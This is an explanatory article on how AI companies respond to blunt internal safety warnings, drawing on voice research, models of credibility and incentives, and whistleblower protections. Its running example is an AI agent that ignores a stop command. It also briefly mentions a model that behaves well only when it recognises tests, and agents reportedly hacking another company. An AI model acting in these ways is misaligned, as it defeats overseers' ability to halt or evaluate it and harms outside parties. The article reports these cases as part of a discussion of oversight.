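# How AI developers handle blunt internal safety warnings and the people who give them

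## What a blunt warning is, and the ways a company can respond

Employees who see danger in their work sometimes say so in harsh or confrontational terms. Companies act on some of these warnings and set others aside, and some of the people who gave them later lose their jobs. For about fifty years, management researchers have studied what happens when employees speak up, and courts and accident investigators have also documented cases. The subject is a current concern at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, in part because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that Scripps News and other outlets reported in October 2026. The main question is whether the tone of a warning leads an organisation to discount its content. Other possible explanations are who gives the warning, which channel they use, and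 what the listener stands to lose.

### One warning in three wordings

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, and finds that it sometimes ignores the command to stop. The company plans to release the agent on Thursday. The engineer could write to the manager in charge of the release in any of these ways:

- Hedged: "This may be nothing, and I could be misreading the logs, but it looks as though the agent kept working after the stop command in 4 of our 50 test runs. Might it make sense to hold Thursday's release until we know why?"
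- Direct and polite: "The agent kept working after the stop command in 4 of our 50 test runs. Please hold Thursday's release until we know why."
- Direct and insulting: "The agent kept working after the stop command in 4 of our 50 test runs. Anyone competent would have caught this. Hold Thursday's release until we know why, or admit that you care more about the date than about whether we can switch the thing off."

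The content of a warning is the information and requests in it. Here the content stays the same: four failures in fifty runs, an unknown cause, and a request to wait. The manner is how the engineer says it. The channel is who receives the warning and how it reaches them, in this case a private message to a manager. The engineer could have posted the same words in a company-wide forum or sent them to a newspaper.

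A blunt warning states a danger or a fault outright, and it need not be rude. Researchers measure bluntness and rudeness separately. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of 163 articles, catalogues the questionnaires they use. One measures directness by whether an employee is explicit about what should improve and comes to the point. Another measures "destructive" speech by whether the employee bad-mouths company policies or makes insulting comments about work programmes. *Say it as it is* (Lam, Lee and Sui, 2018) likewise treats directness, politeness and the speaker's credibility as three different things. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on the safety of very capable AI, was blunt without being abusive on leaving in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*).

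Manner and content are hard to separate, however. "I could be misreading the logs" may be politeness or real doubt, and a manager who takes it as doubt has received a weaker warning. The insulting message also contains a claim about the manager's motives. That claim may be false even if the count of failures is right, and a manager who knows it is false has some reason to question the rest of the message. The questionnaire on destructive speech has a similar problem, because one of its items covers criticism that is both harsh and unfounded. A high score may therefore reflect rudeness, error or both.

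An employee can give much the same warning inside a company and then in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that colleagues recognised the message, and that one wrote in a staff group chat, "It's just public-facing now."

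### Four outcomes that people run together

The manager who opens the insulting message might disbelieve it and decide that the engineer is a hothead who misread the logs. Or the manager might believe that all four failures are real and release the agent anyway, because a competitor launches on Friday or because four in fifty seems tolerable. The manager might also check the logs and postpone the release, but resent the engineer for years. Or the manager might postpone the release and thank the engineer in front of the team, then write a poor performance review.

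Any of these responses can happen without the others. A manager can like an engineer and still think the engineer is wrong. A company can punish someone for a warning its executives fully believe, since an accurate warning may be the most embarrassing kind. It can also act on a warning it doubts. Rob Wiblin's 2026 essay in favour of louder criticism, *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies give in to criticism partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. If Wiblin is right, a harsh warning could change what a company does without persuading anyone there.

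The distinction matters for anyone deciding how to word a warning. Gentler wording might help overcome disbelief or dislike, but it will do much less for an engineer whose manager believes the warning and has promised the board a Thursday release.

In everyday language, "the tone led to dismissal" may mean that the manager disregarded the claim or that the company fired the person who made it, and evidence of one doesn't establish the other.

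Research questionnaires also blur different kinds of response. Management researchers often measure endorsement, meaning a manager's favourable response to what an employee has raised, including willingness to act on it or pass it to a superior. Nieberle and Fladerer object that the most common questionnaire combines agreement and action. Some items cover whether the manager would take the comments to a supervisor, and others cover whether the manager agrees with them or finds them valuable. A different questionnaire includes an item on whether the manager would recommend the employee for promotion. A low score could therefore mean that the manager doubts the claim, will not spend effort on it, or does not like the employee. Nieberle and Fladerer propose a replacement with three items, all about putting the suggestion into effect.

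Retaliation is harm done to a person because they gave a warning, and it ranges from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. The reason for the harm can be hard to establish, since an employer may dismiss someone soon after a warning for an unrelated reason, or may use an unrelated reason as cover. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) counts deliberate isolation of an employee as retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If the manager marks the engineer down for the insulting message, the manager will call it feedback, the engineer will call it retaliation, and each can cite such a policy in support.

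### Who hears a warning

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is a useful guide to who might receive a warning. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative rates it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. Other companies will have different committees, but most large employers have the same basic offices.

The policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. Employees should normally raise safety concerns in their ordinary work, in research discussions and launch meetings. If that doesn't resolve a concern, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line. Compliance can then take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the Safety Advisory Group is an internal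 committee whose leadership rotates yearly. According to OpenAI's account of the board committee's founding in 2024, the committee makes recommendations to the full board.

| Recipient | What tends to arrive there | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Concerns from daily work | Change the work, pass the concern up or drop it; also rates the warner's performance |
| Safety team | Technical evidence about a model | Repeat the test and advise |
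| Safety committee | Concerns that others have escalated | Weigh the risk and advise leadership |
| Board or board committee | The most serious concerns | Question or overrule executives |
| Human resources | Complaints about behaviour | Investigate and recommend discipline |
| Legal and compliance | Possible breaches of law or policy | Investigate, keep records, escalate |
| Security | Suspected leaks and misuse of access | Investigate staff |
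| External evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Test, examine and report within agreed limits |
| Regulators | Possible breaches of law, catastrophic risks | Use whatever powers the law gives them |
| Press | Anything a source will share | Publish |

Human resources and security staff both receive warnings and investigate employees. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes bullying and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, so a message sent as a safety concern can lead to a case against its sender. The wording could affect whether this happens. If the message is insulting, a manager can forward it to human resources as a complaint about behaviour, and the people who then judge it may know a lot about workplace conduct but nothing about stop commands.

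External evaluators are outside bodies that a developer lets test its models or examine its incidents. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", though Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* notes that the company told its staff not to share model architectures with them. An employee may therefore have a duty to speak freely to an evaluator about one topic but breach confidentiality by discussing another.

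OpenAI's policy lets staff approach regulators without telling the company first, and names the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California Attorney General among others. It gives no such general permission for the press, and classes media leaks as misconduct. Employees still go to reporters. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts that Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for its November 2026 account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that staff considered too dangerous to release.

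### Voice, whistleblowing, leaking and resigning in public

Management researchers use the term "voice" for employees raising problems or suggestions at work. Nieberle and Fladerer limit it to speech that is voluntary, meant constructively and addressed to someone inside the organisation. Most safety warnings express concern about harm, and Nieberle and Fladerer find that managers and colleagues receive such concerns less warmly than suggestions for improvement.

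A whistleblower is a present or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The standard definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), is similar but refers to illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* gives both that definition and a narrower one that covers only releases of information outside normal channels. In Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, the preferred term for reports made inside the organisation is "internal reporting". On the broad definition, an engineer who writes to the board about a concealed test failure is already a whistleblower, and the same message is also voice. The engineer may still lack legal protection. A protected disclosure is a report for which a law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, and many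 sincere warnings are not covered by any such law.

Leaking means passing on information that the company has not authorised anyone to release. A leak may contain no warning, as when someone leaks a product plan. OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. That distinction can be hard to apply in AI, because the proof that a system is dangerous may consist of details about how the system works.

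A company can no longer fire someone who has publicly resigned, but it can still use money to keep them quiet. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company, often in return for money or equity. According to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*, OpenAI's exit terms until 2024 put departing employees at risk of losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision and would change it. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, said publicly that he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

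### What the evidence can show

Only an experiment can keep a warning's content the same and change how it is expressed, as the three invented messages do, and so show that wording causes a change in response. The weakness of experiments is realism, because participants usually read a short scenario and have no release date to protect. Nieberle and Fladerer add that in a typical scenario an employee objects to a manager's plan and offers another, so the manager may be reacting to the concern, to the alternative or to being contradicted.

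Surveys cover real workplaces, but many collect answers from each person only once, so they cannot establish what came first. Memory can also distort the answers, because a manager who already thinks well of an employee will tend to remember that employee's remarks as constructive. Samples of whistleblower cases show what retaliation looks like but overrepresent people with a grievance to report. Researchers can use formal models of belief and incentive to work out what a sensible listener should conclude from a harsh warning, and when a listener gains by ignoring it, but not to measure how often real managers behave that way.

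Accident inquiries are useful because they draw on original documents and the outcome is known. But they start from disasters, so they seldom cover false alarms or warnings that someone heeded in time. Court decisions often quote the disputed words and settle whether an employer could lawfully punish someone for them, but that doesn't show whether anyone believed them. Statutes and company policies set out rights and promises. Cases at AI developers are the most relevant, but they are few, recent and contested.

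Those cases are especially hard to interpret because two pieces of information are usually missing: the company's reason and the original message. Companies rarely say that tone was the reason for a decision, and they have a reason not to, since saying so would tie the decision to the warning. OpenAI says that it generally keeps individual employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, while one researcher it dismissed reported getting a reason orally but nothing in writing, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders also rarely see the original message. They have only the description given by the sender, who has a strong incentive to remember it as polite. The company's account and the sender's would not be enough to show which of the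 three messages the engineer sent.

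## How much a listener should believe a harsh warning, and what the listener's incentives do

A manager who opens the insulting message about the agent has both the failure count and the engineer's anger as evidence. If the manager can check the logs in an hour, the anger hardly matters. Tone matters as evidence when a claim is hard to check, such as a researcher's suspicion that a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. The manager then has reason to ask how often this person uses that tone when nothing is wrong.

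### When harsh words are informative

The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal, such as a harsh warning, should change a listener's belief that a problem is real. It is the probability of the signal if the problem is real divided by its probability if the problem is not real. A signal that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should leave the belief unchanged. To update the belief, the listener states it as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

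Suppose that one in ten of the warnings a manager receives concerns a real problem, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Colleague A uses harsh words in 30% of real cases and 3% of false alarms. Harsh words from A are therefore ten times as likely when the problem is real, which raises the odds to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%. Colleague B is harsh about nearly anything B cares about, and uses harsh words in 60% of real cases and 20% of false alarms. Harsh words from B are only three times as likely when the problem is real, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The manager should therefore give the same harsh warning about twice as much belief when it comes from A, because A is more selective about using harsh words.

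A calm tone is also evidence about whether a concern is real. When A raises a concern calmly, the chance that it is real falls from 10% to 7.4%, because A would have been harsh about some of the real ones. When B raises one calmly, the chance falls to 5.3%.

This assumes the manager knows who is speaking. If a manager hears harsh words from a stranger who seems equally likely to resemble A or B, the manager should settle on about 30%. Someone like A loses more than twenty percentage points of credibility by being unknown. Strangers are hard to avoid in a company that grows quickly, and Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. Even a manager who knows the speaker well has to guess the percentages from memory, because few people give enough serious warnings for anyone to measure their accuracy.

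### When the listener's share of the loss decides

If an inquiry costs the company 1 unit and always catches a real problem in time, and a missed problem costs it 20, then an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1 in 20, or 5%. Every warning from A or B, harsh or calm, implies a chance higher than that. On these numbers, tone should not affect the decision for the company as a whole.

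The manager's own calculation can be very different. Suppose the manager bears the full burden of an inquiry, which takes up the team's time, but only a tenth of the loss from a missed problem, because the rest falls on other departments, shareholders and the public. The manager then loses 2 from a missed problem, so an inquiry is worthwhile for the manager only if the chance of a problem is above 50%. The manager therefore looks into A's harsh warnings and ignores everything B says.

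| Warning | Chance the problem is real | Company (needs 5%) | Manager bearing half the loss (needs 10%) | Manager bearing a tenth (needs 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harsh | 53% | Inquire | Inquire | Inquire |
| B, harsh | 25% | Inquire | Inquire | Ignore |
| A, calm | 7.4% | Inquire | Ignore | Ignore |
| B, calm | 5.3% | Inquire | Ignore | Ignore |

Out of 1,000 warnings from A, 100 concern real problems. The manager who bears a tenth of the loss investigates 57 warnings, finds 30 real problems and misses 70. This costs the company 1,457 units, compared with 1,000 for investigating every warning, but it costs the manager only 197. The manager understands the evidence and still makes a bad decision for the company.

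Advising B to be gentler would not help here, because a softer message from B is even less likely to reach 50%, at least until B has been selective for long enough that the manager notices. Raising the manager's share of the loss from a tenth to a half would get B's harsh warnings investigated at once.

A release date makes matters worse. Suppose the inquiry would delay Thursday's release, raising the cost of the inquiry from 1 to 3. The company should still investigate any warning with more than a 15% chance of being right. But a manager who bears a tenth of the loss would pay 3 to avoid a loss of 2, and so would have no incentive to investigate even if the warning were certain to be right.

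Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, derives a similar rule for managers in Britain's health service, but also accounts for how long they expect to stay in the job. In the model, a manager refuses to investigate a report when the burden of an inquiry outweighs three things combined: the credit for confirming a genuine report, the risk that someone later exposes the refusal, and the future harm that an inquiry would stop. A manager who expects to leave soon gives little weight to exposure or future harm. Ercole assumes that the credit alone does not outweigh the burden of investigating a typical report, so short tenure pushes managers towards refusal. Tougher legal penalties help only in proportion to the chance that the refusal is exposed. Ercole illustrates the model with hospital scandals but does not fit it to data.

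### What punishment does to the warnings that arrive

The percentages for A and B depend partly on how the company treats people who give warnings, because people choose their words with the consequences in mind. If the company punishes bluntness, some people soften their warnings and others stop giving them. Because of this selection effect, the blunt warnings it still receives come from an unusual group.

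Of the 57 harsh warnings in the earlier example, 30 were about real problems and 27 were false alarms. Suppose the company starts marking people down for harshness, and this deters those who are unsure more than those who are sure. Perhaps 12 of the 30 correct warnings and 3 of the 27 false alarms are still given harshly. A harsh warning is now right 80% of the time, which may well please the manager. But the manager finds 12 real problems instead of 30, because the other 18 warnings are either given in softer words, which this manager ignores, or not given at all.

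People may also stay blunt because they have less to lose, perhaps because they are rich, have another job lined up, or are about to leave. If they are no better informed than their colleagues, punishment might leave 10 of the 30 real warnings and 9 of the 27 false ones. Harsh warnings would still be right 53% of the time, so the company would have lost two-thirds of them without making the rest more reliable.

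Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is hard to place between these cases. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere, since someone who privately doubted the danger would be less likely to forgo them to announce it, but it is weaker evidence that he was right. He had also been at the company for only four months, and he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was not giving up everything he had earned in the industry.

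Fear of seeming extreme may have stopped other people from giving warnings. According to an article in The Irish Times, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long avoided speaking publicly because they were scared of being thought too alarmist. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out in the days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have made it safer for them to do so, but they may also have been responding to the alarming incidents of the summer that had just passed.

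### Denial that spreads through a group

The manager who bears a tenth of the loss sees the danger and ignores it. People can also convince themselves that there is no danger, and *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how that habit spreads. Several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept or suppress it, then decide whether to keep working. They care about the eventual result but also about how hopeful they feel while they wait, so ignoring bad news can benefit them even when they gain no money from it.

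Whether denial spreads among colleagues depends on how one person's denial affects the others. If colleagues press on with a project that is still mildly useful, their optimism makes the bad news easier to bear, so a realist can stay realistic. Pressing on with a harmful project makes the truth worse and so more tempting to avoid. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion.

In an invented example, good news has a 90% chance. If everyone works, the project is worth 10 to each member after good news and −5 after bad news. Half of that value depends on the member's own effort and half on the average effort of colleagues. Working subtracts 1 from a member's payoff, suppressing the news subtracts almost nothing, and hope counts for a third as much as the final result. In Bénabou's equations, a member who suppresses bad news then loses 4.33 by working on a project that ought to stop. Denial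 brings 4.17 in hope if colleagues face the facts, which is less than the loss, but 4.5 if they are in denial too, which is more. The same people can therefore settle into either realism or denial after the same news.

More generally, both outcomes are possible, for some strength of hope, when

(1 − q) × (H − L) < d × (−L)

Here q is the chance of good news, H and L are the project's values after good and bad news, and d is the share of a member's payoff that depends on others. In the example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2.5. A higher d makes denial more likely, so people whose fortunes depend heavily on their colleagues' choices are more prone to it. In a hierarchy, attitudes to bad news tend to spread mostly from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's bad decisions.

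Bénabou also considers a dissenter who tries to remind a group of bad news it is in denial about. The group may refuse to listen or turn on the dissenter, even though its members would have been better off, on average, if they had agreed in advance to protect dissent. This is a reason to set up whistleblower protections before anyone has bad news to avoid.

The model leaves out much of what happens in a real warning. Everyone in it sees the same news, so no engineer knows something the manager doesn't, and the dissenter's wording has no effect. One can still tentatively conclude that a polite warning could be easier to ignore than a harsh one. The model includes a penalty for suppressing news, and a warning that is hard to forget would presumably raise it. In the example, raising the penalty by 0.2 is enough to make denial a losing choice even among deniers.

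It is less clear that AI developers are in denial. They match one of Bénabou's descriptions of organisations at risk, because they have a new and complex technology that usually pays well but could occasionally end in disaster. But Bénabou also expects denial where people have few ways out, and AI researchers can easily find other jobs. The companies also discuss the danger openly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Staff might still be in denial about a particular test result that threatens a release. For a company as a whole, though, the manager who believes a warning and doesn't act on it seems a better fit.

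### Threats against the person who reports

Someone may also frighten the engineer into silence, a possibility that neither the worked example nor Bénabou's model includes. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem with three players. A principal wants to stop misconduct but cannot see it. An agent may be misbehaving. A monitor knows what the agent is doing and can send the principal a report, which the principal cannot verify. The agent sees whether the principal intervenes and can credibly threaten to punish the monitor for an intervention.

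In an AI company, the principal might be a safety committee, the agent a manager who is concealing failed tests, and the monitor an engineer on the manager's team. If the committee inspects a team only when somebody reports it, any inspection proves that somebody talked. The manager can then tell the engineer, "If they inspect us, you're finished." The manager loses nothing by making this threat, because it keeps the engineer quiet, so no inspection comes and the manager never has to carry it out.

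If the committee also inspects one team in five at random, the engineer who stays silent still faces a one-in-five chance of punishment, so silence offers less protection. To carry out the threat, the manager must sometimes punish an engineer who said nothing, which hurts the manager if the engineer is useful. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them, and that a good policy has to blur the link between a report and an intervention. So a committee that receives no reports can't conclude that there are no problems.

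A field experiment supports the idea that deniability increases reporting. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers (2,245, according to VoxDev) at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about their supervisors. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had complained. Reporting of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and of threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. However, these were yes-or-no answers about a worker's own experience, and a safety warning usually needs an explanation.

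Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply the problem to AI developers and find that protecting deniability makes audits more likely to miss the team with the most reports. If only a few employees knew about a danger, an outside audit soon after one of them reports it can reveal who spoke. Suppose an auditor watches ten teams and promises that one report will change the chance of any pattern of audits by at most 10 percentage points. Choosing teams at random would miss the most-reported team 90% of the time. Mixing random choices with choices based on reports, a method Richter and Kusner attribute to Chassang and Padró i Miquel, would still miss it at least 80% of the time. They instead propose adding random noise to running totals of reports, which works well once one team's total is far enough above the others'. But under the auditor's promise,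 a lone report can raise the chance of an audit by no more than 10 points, which is a serious limitation if only one engineer has seen the logs.

More witnesses do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) show that when a convicted offender faces a very heavy punishment, reports from several potential victims can become almost uninformative, partly because each wants to report only if others do. One of their remedies is a lighter punishment. Ercole adds that colleagues who support a report expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may stay silent about a problem they believe is real. Protecting the original reporter from dismissal does not remove colleagues' fear of scrutiny, so it can increase the number of reports without increasing the number confirmed. Some colleagues may even file complaints that make the reporter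 look malicious, and an insulting message would presumably make such complaints easier to write.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel leave out tone as well. They assume a principal who wants the truth, whereas the engineer reporting the stop-command failures writes directly to the manager who would bear the consequences of a delay. Because the message is signed, random inspections can't hide the engineer's identity from that manager.

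### What AI developers stand to gain and lose

Competition makes it harder for an AI developer to hold an inquiry, because a delay gives rivals time. Coxon told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", although he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Some of the pressure comes from the companies' own plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the commentator thezvi interprets the filing as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. thezvi also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development alone. The companies fear that an agreement to pause together could break competition law, according to the report in The Irish Times.

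Release dates matter financially. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for a global slowdown, released a flagship model and filed to sell shares within a fortnight (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, 2026). But a release date is not always decisive. OpenAI held back a model in September after poor results in safety evaluations (L.A. Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*,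 2026).

Public listings add investors whose money depends on growth. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, Nolan reports, before slipping closer to $1 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but Altman has signalled that it will not go ahead for now, according to the L.A. Times. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. Those investors can't force faster releases by vote, because the founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains. Anthropic's spending commitments may be a stronger pressure. By thezvi's count, it has about $800 billion in computing commitments and $131 billion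 in cash and short-term investments, so it needs revenue to keep growing.

A developer bears part of the loss from ignoring a warning. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage its own business through public backlash and new regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. That gives the company a commercial reason to listen, which is enough when a fault would embarrass it or drive away customers. For a catastrophe it may be far too little, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while most of the harm falls on people who own no shares. The company is then in the same position as the manager in the worked example, who bears a tenth of the loss.

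Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, gives individual employees these incentives too. An engineer whose savings are in company stock loses money if a warning delays a profitable release, and one who is fired may also lose shares that have not yet vested. Anthropic seems to recognise the danger. Its recruiters ask candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own equity. Some employees say they would accept the loss. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote of being willing to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Such a public statement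 requires much less sacrifice than Coxon's departure did, so it is weaker evidence of what Thomas would do.

A stock market listing can also weaken equity's influence over employees, because those who have sold their shares can afford to leave and so risk less by being blunt. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what sudden wealth would mean for the company. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic describes competition for qualified staff as exceptionally intense, which gives it reason to keep them happy. A researcher whom rivals are trying to hire therefore has some protection when speaking harshly, much more than a replaceable colleague whose shares vest next month.

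## Experiments on how a warning is worded

The manager in the worked example treated the engineer's harsh words as a statistic. Real managers may take offence instead, or find a plain message easier to follow than a tactful one. Experimenters have tested both possibilities.

### Directness as a threat and as a help

In *Say it as it is*, Lam, Lee and Sui compared suggestions that employees made directly with ones they made through questions and hints. They began with two opposing predictions. The first was that managers would feel threatened by a direct suggestion and reject it, because it comes from someone lower in the hierarchy and implies that they have been doing something wrong. The second was that directness would make the point clear, so managers would spend more time thinking about the issue and be more likely to act.

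Both predictions could be true of the same message. "Please hold Thursday's release until we know why" makes it clear to the manager exactly what the engineer wants, but it also has a junior person telling a senior one what to do. Lam, Lee and Sui therefore asked whether the speaker's politeness and credibility affect the result.

They ran one experiment and two field studies. *How Employees Can Speak Up and Have Their Voices Heard*, a summary by the consultancy CMA, says the experiment was an online survey and the field studies took place at a support management company in the United States and a solar energy manufacturer in China. Participants rated directness on the four statements that Nieberle and Fladerer reproduce, about being explicit and coming to the point. Politeness meant respectful language, and credibility meant seeming competent and knowledgeable. Participants recalled a particular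 occasion before rating it, which should make their answers depend less on their general opinion of the employee.

Direct suggestions won more endorsement in the experiment and the American company when the speaker was credible, and in the Chinese company when the speaker was polite. *Say what you need to say*, which seems to be an earlier account of the same research, adds that even when a direct suggestion was impolite, managers were more likely to endorse it if they thought the employee credible. So the insulting message might still win endorsement if it came from an engineer with a strong reputation.

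CMA attributes the Chinese result to a work culture in which managers expect respect. That may be right, but there was only one company from each country, so the difference could equally come from the industry or the particular managers.

### Why this is not evidence that bluntness works

Lam, Lee and Sui found an interaction effect, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The scores below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are an invented example.

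| Speaker | Indirect suggestion | Direct suggestion | Effect of directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Credible | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |

Statisticians would summarise the table as

endorsement = 3.5 − 0.1 × direct + 1.0 × credible + 0.8 × (direct × credible)

where "direct" and "credible" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last term is the interaction. Its size, 0.8, is the gap between the effect of directness for credible speakers and its effect for everyone else.

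The average effect of directness depends on how many of the speakers are credible. Directness raises endorsement by 0.3 on average if half of them are, but lowers it by 0.02 if only one in ten is. A careless reader could conclude from the first average that bluntness works. Neither average is much use to the engineer, who needs to know which row of the table applies.

The finding also isn't a reason to be rude. The engineer's polite message would score as well on the four statements as the insulting one, because an insult doesn't make a request clearer. An employee who worries about being too vague can therefore remove the hedges and still be polite.

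The two field studies also depend on memory, and a manager who liked a suggestion may remember it as clear. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the wording.

Some advice for practitioners goes too far in the other direction. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice* cites the same research as evidence that respect, friendliness, empathy and humble language make endorsement more likely. This is plausible as general advice, but it omits an important condition on the finding.

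### Putting the point as a question

Chak Fu Lam and other colleagues later studied a softer approach, phrasing a suggestion as a question. *Challenging the status quo in a non‐challenging way* (Lam, Romney and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 373 employees and 178 leaders at a transportation company, conducted in several waves, and an experiment in which 243 full-time workers read a short scenario. Suggestions phrased as questions gained more endorsement, particularly from dominant leaders, because the questions gave leaders a greater sense of power. *Like on the game show* (Tippie College of Business, 2023) gives an example: "Have we thought about having fewer meetings to increase productivity?" Daniel Newton, one of the researchers, said there that leaders may even come to believe they helped think of the idea.

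This seems to conflict with *Say it as it is*, which counted questions as indirect. But Lam and colleagues accept that directness helps by making a message clear, and a question can also be clear. The question "Should we hold Thursday's release until we know why the agent ignored the stop command in 4 of our 50 test runs?" contains every fact in the engineer's polite message and gives no order.

A question has a disadvantage for a warning that it doesn't have for a suggestion about meetings, though, because the manager can answer "no" and later say, truthfully, that nobody asked for a delay. If the engineer believes the release is dangerous, the question also understates that belief. A reasonable compromise is to ask first, then request the delay outright if the answer is no.

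Formal politeness may not always help either. Nieberle and Fladerer report that when managers are close to an employee, they find colloquial wording from that employee easier to take in than polite wording. An engineer who normally jokes with the manager could confuse them by suddenly writing formally.

How the person usually speaks may also matter. *How voicer humility influences managerial voice endorsement* (2024) observes that humble employees seldom challenge anyone forcefully, so a challenge from one of them is unexpected. It reports on 188 pairs of managers and subordinates and an experiment with 434 managers. According to Nieberle and Fladerer's summary, managers endorsed humble speakers more. Nieberle and Fladerer also cite evidence that employees who stay silent strategically until a good moment to speak are thought to make better suggestions. Both findings fit the earlier comparison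 of A, who rarely used harsh words, with B, who often did, though managers who react to surprise aren't necessarily calculating likelihood ratios.

### Pointing out harm and suggesting improvements

Management researchers also classify voice by its content. Promotive voice suggests an improvement, such as "We could automate our tests of the stop command." Prohibitive voice points out something harmful, as all three of the engineer's messages do. A listener can easily mistake this difference in content for a difference in tone. A report of harm implies that someone, possibly the listener, has failed, so it can sound like an accusation even if it is politely worded.

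In *How Should We Speak*, Cheung and Liu compared promotive and prohibitive wording in an experiment with 99 undergraduates at an American university. The students imagined managing a bus company that was about to introduce new routes. They read one of two versions of what an employee said at a meeting several days before the change, then rated the idea and the employee on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating in the bus scenario | Promotive | Prohibitive | Gap in standard deviations |
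|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of the idea | 5.65 | 5.42 | 0.3 |
| Liking for the employee | 5.07 | 4.52 | 0.7 |
| Employee's performance | 5.47 | 5.00 | 0.5 |

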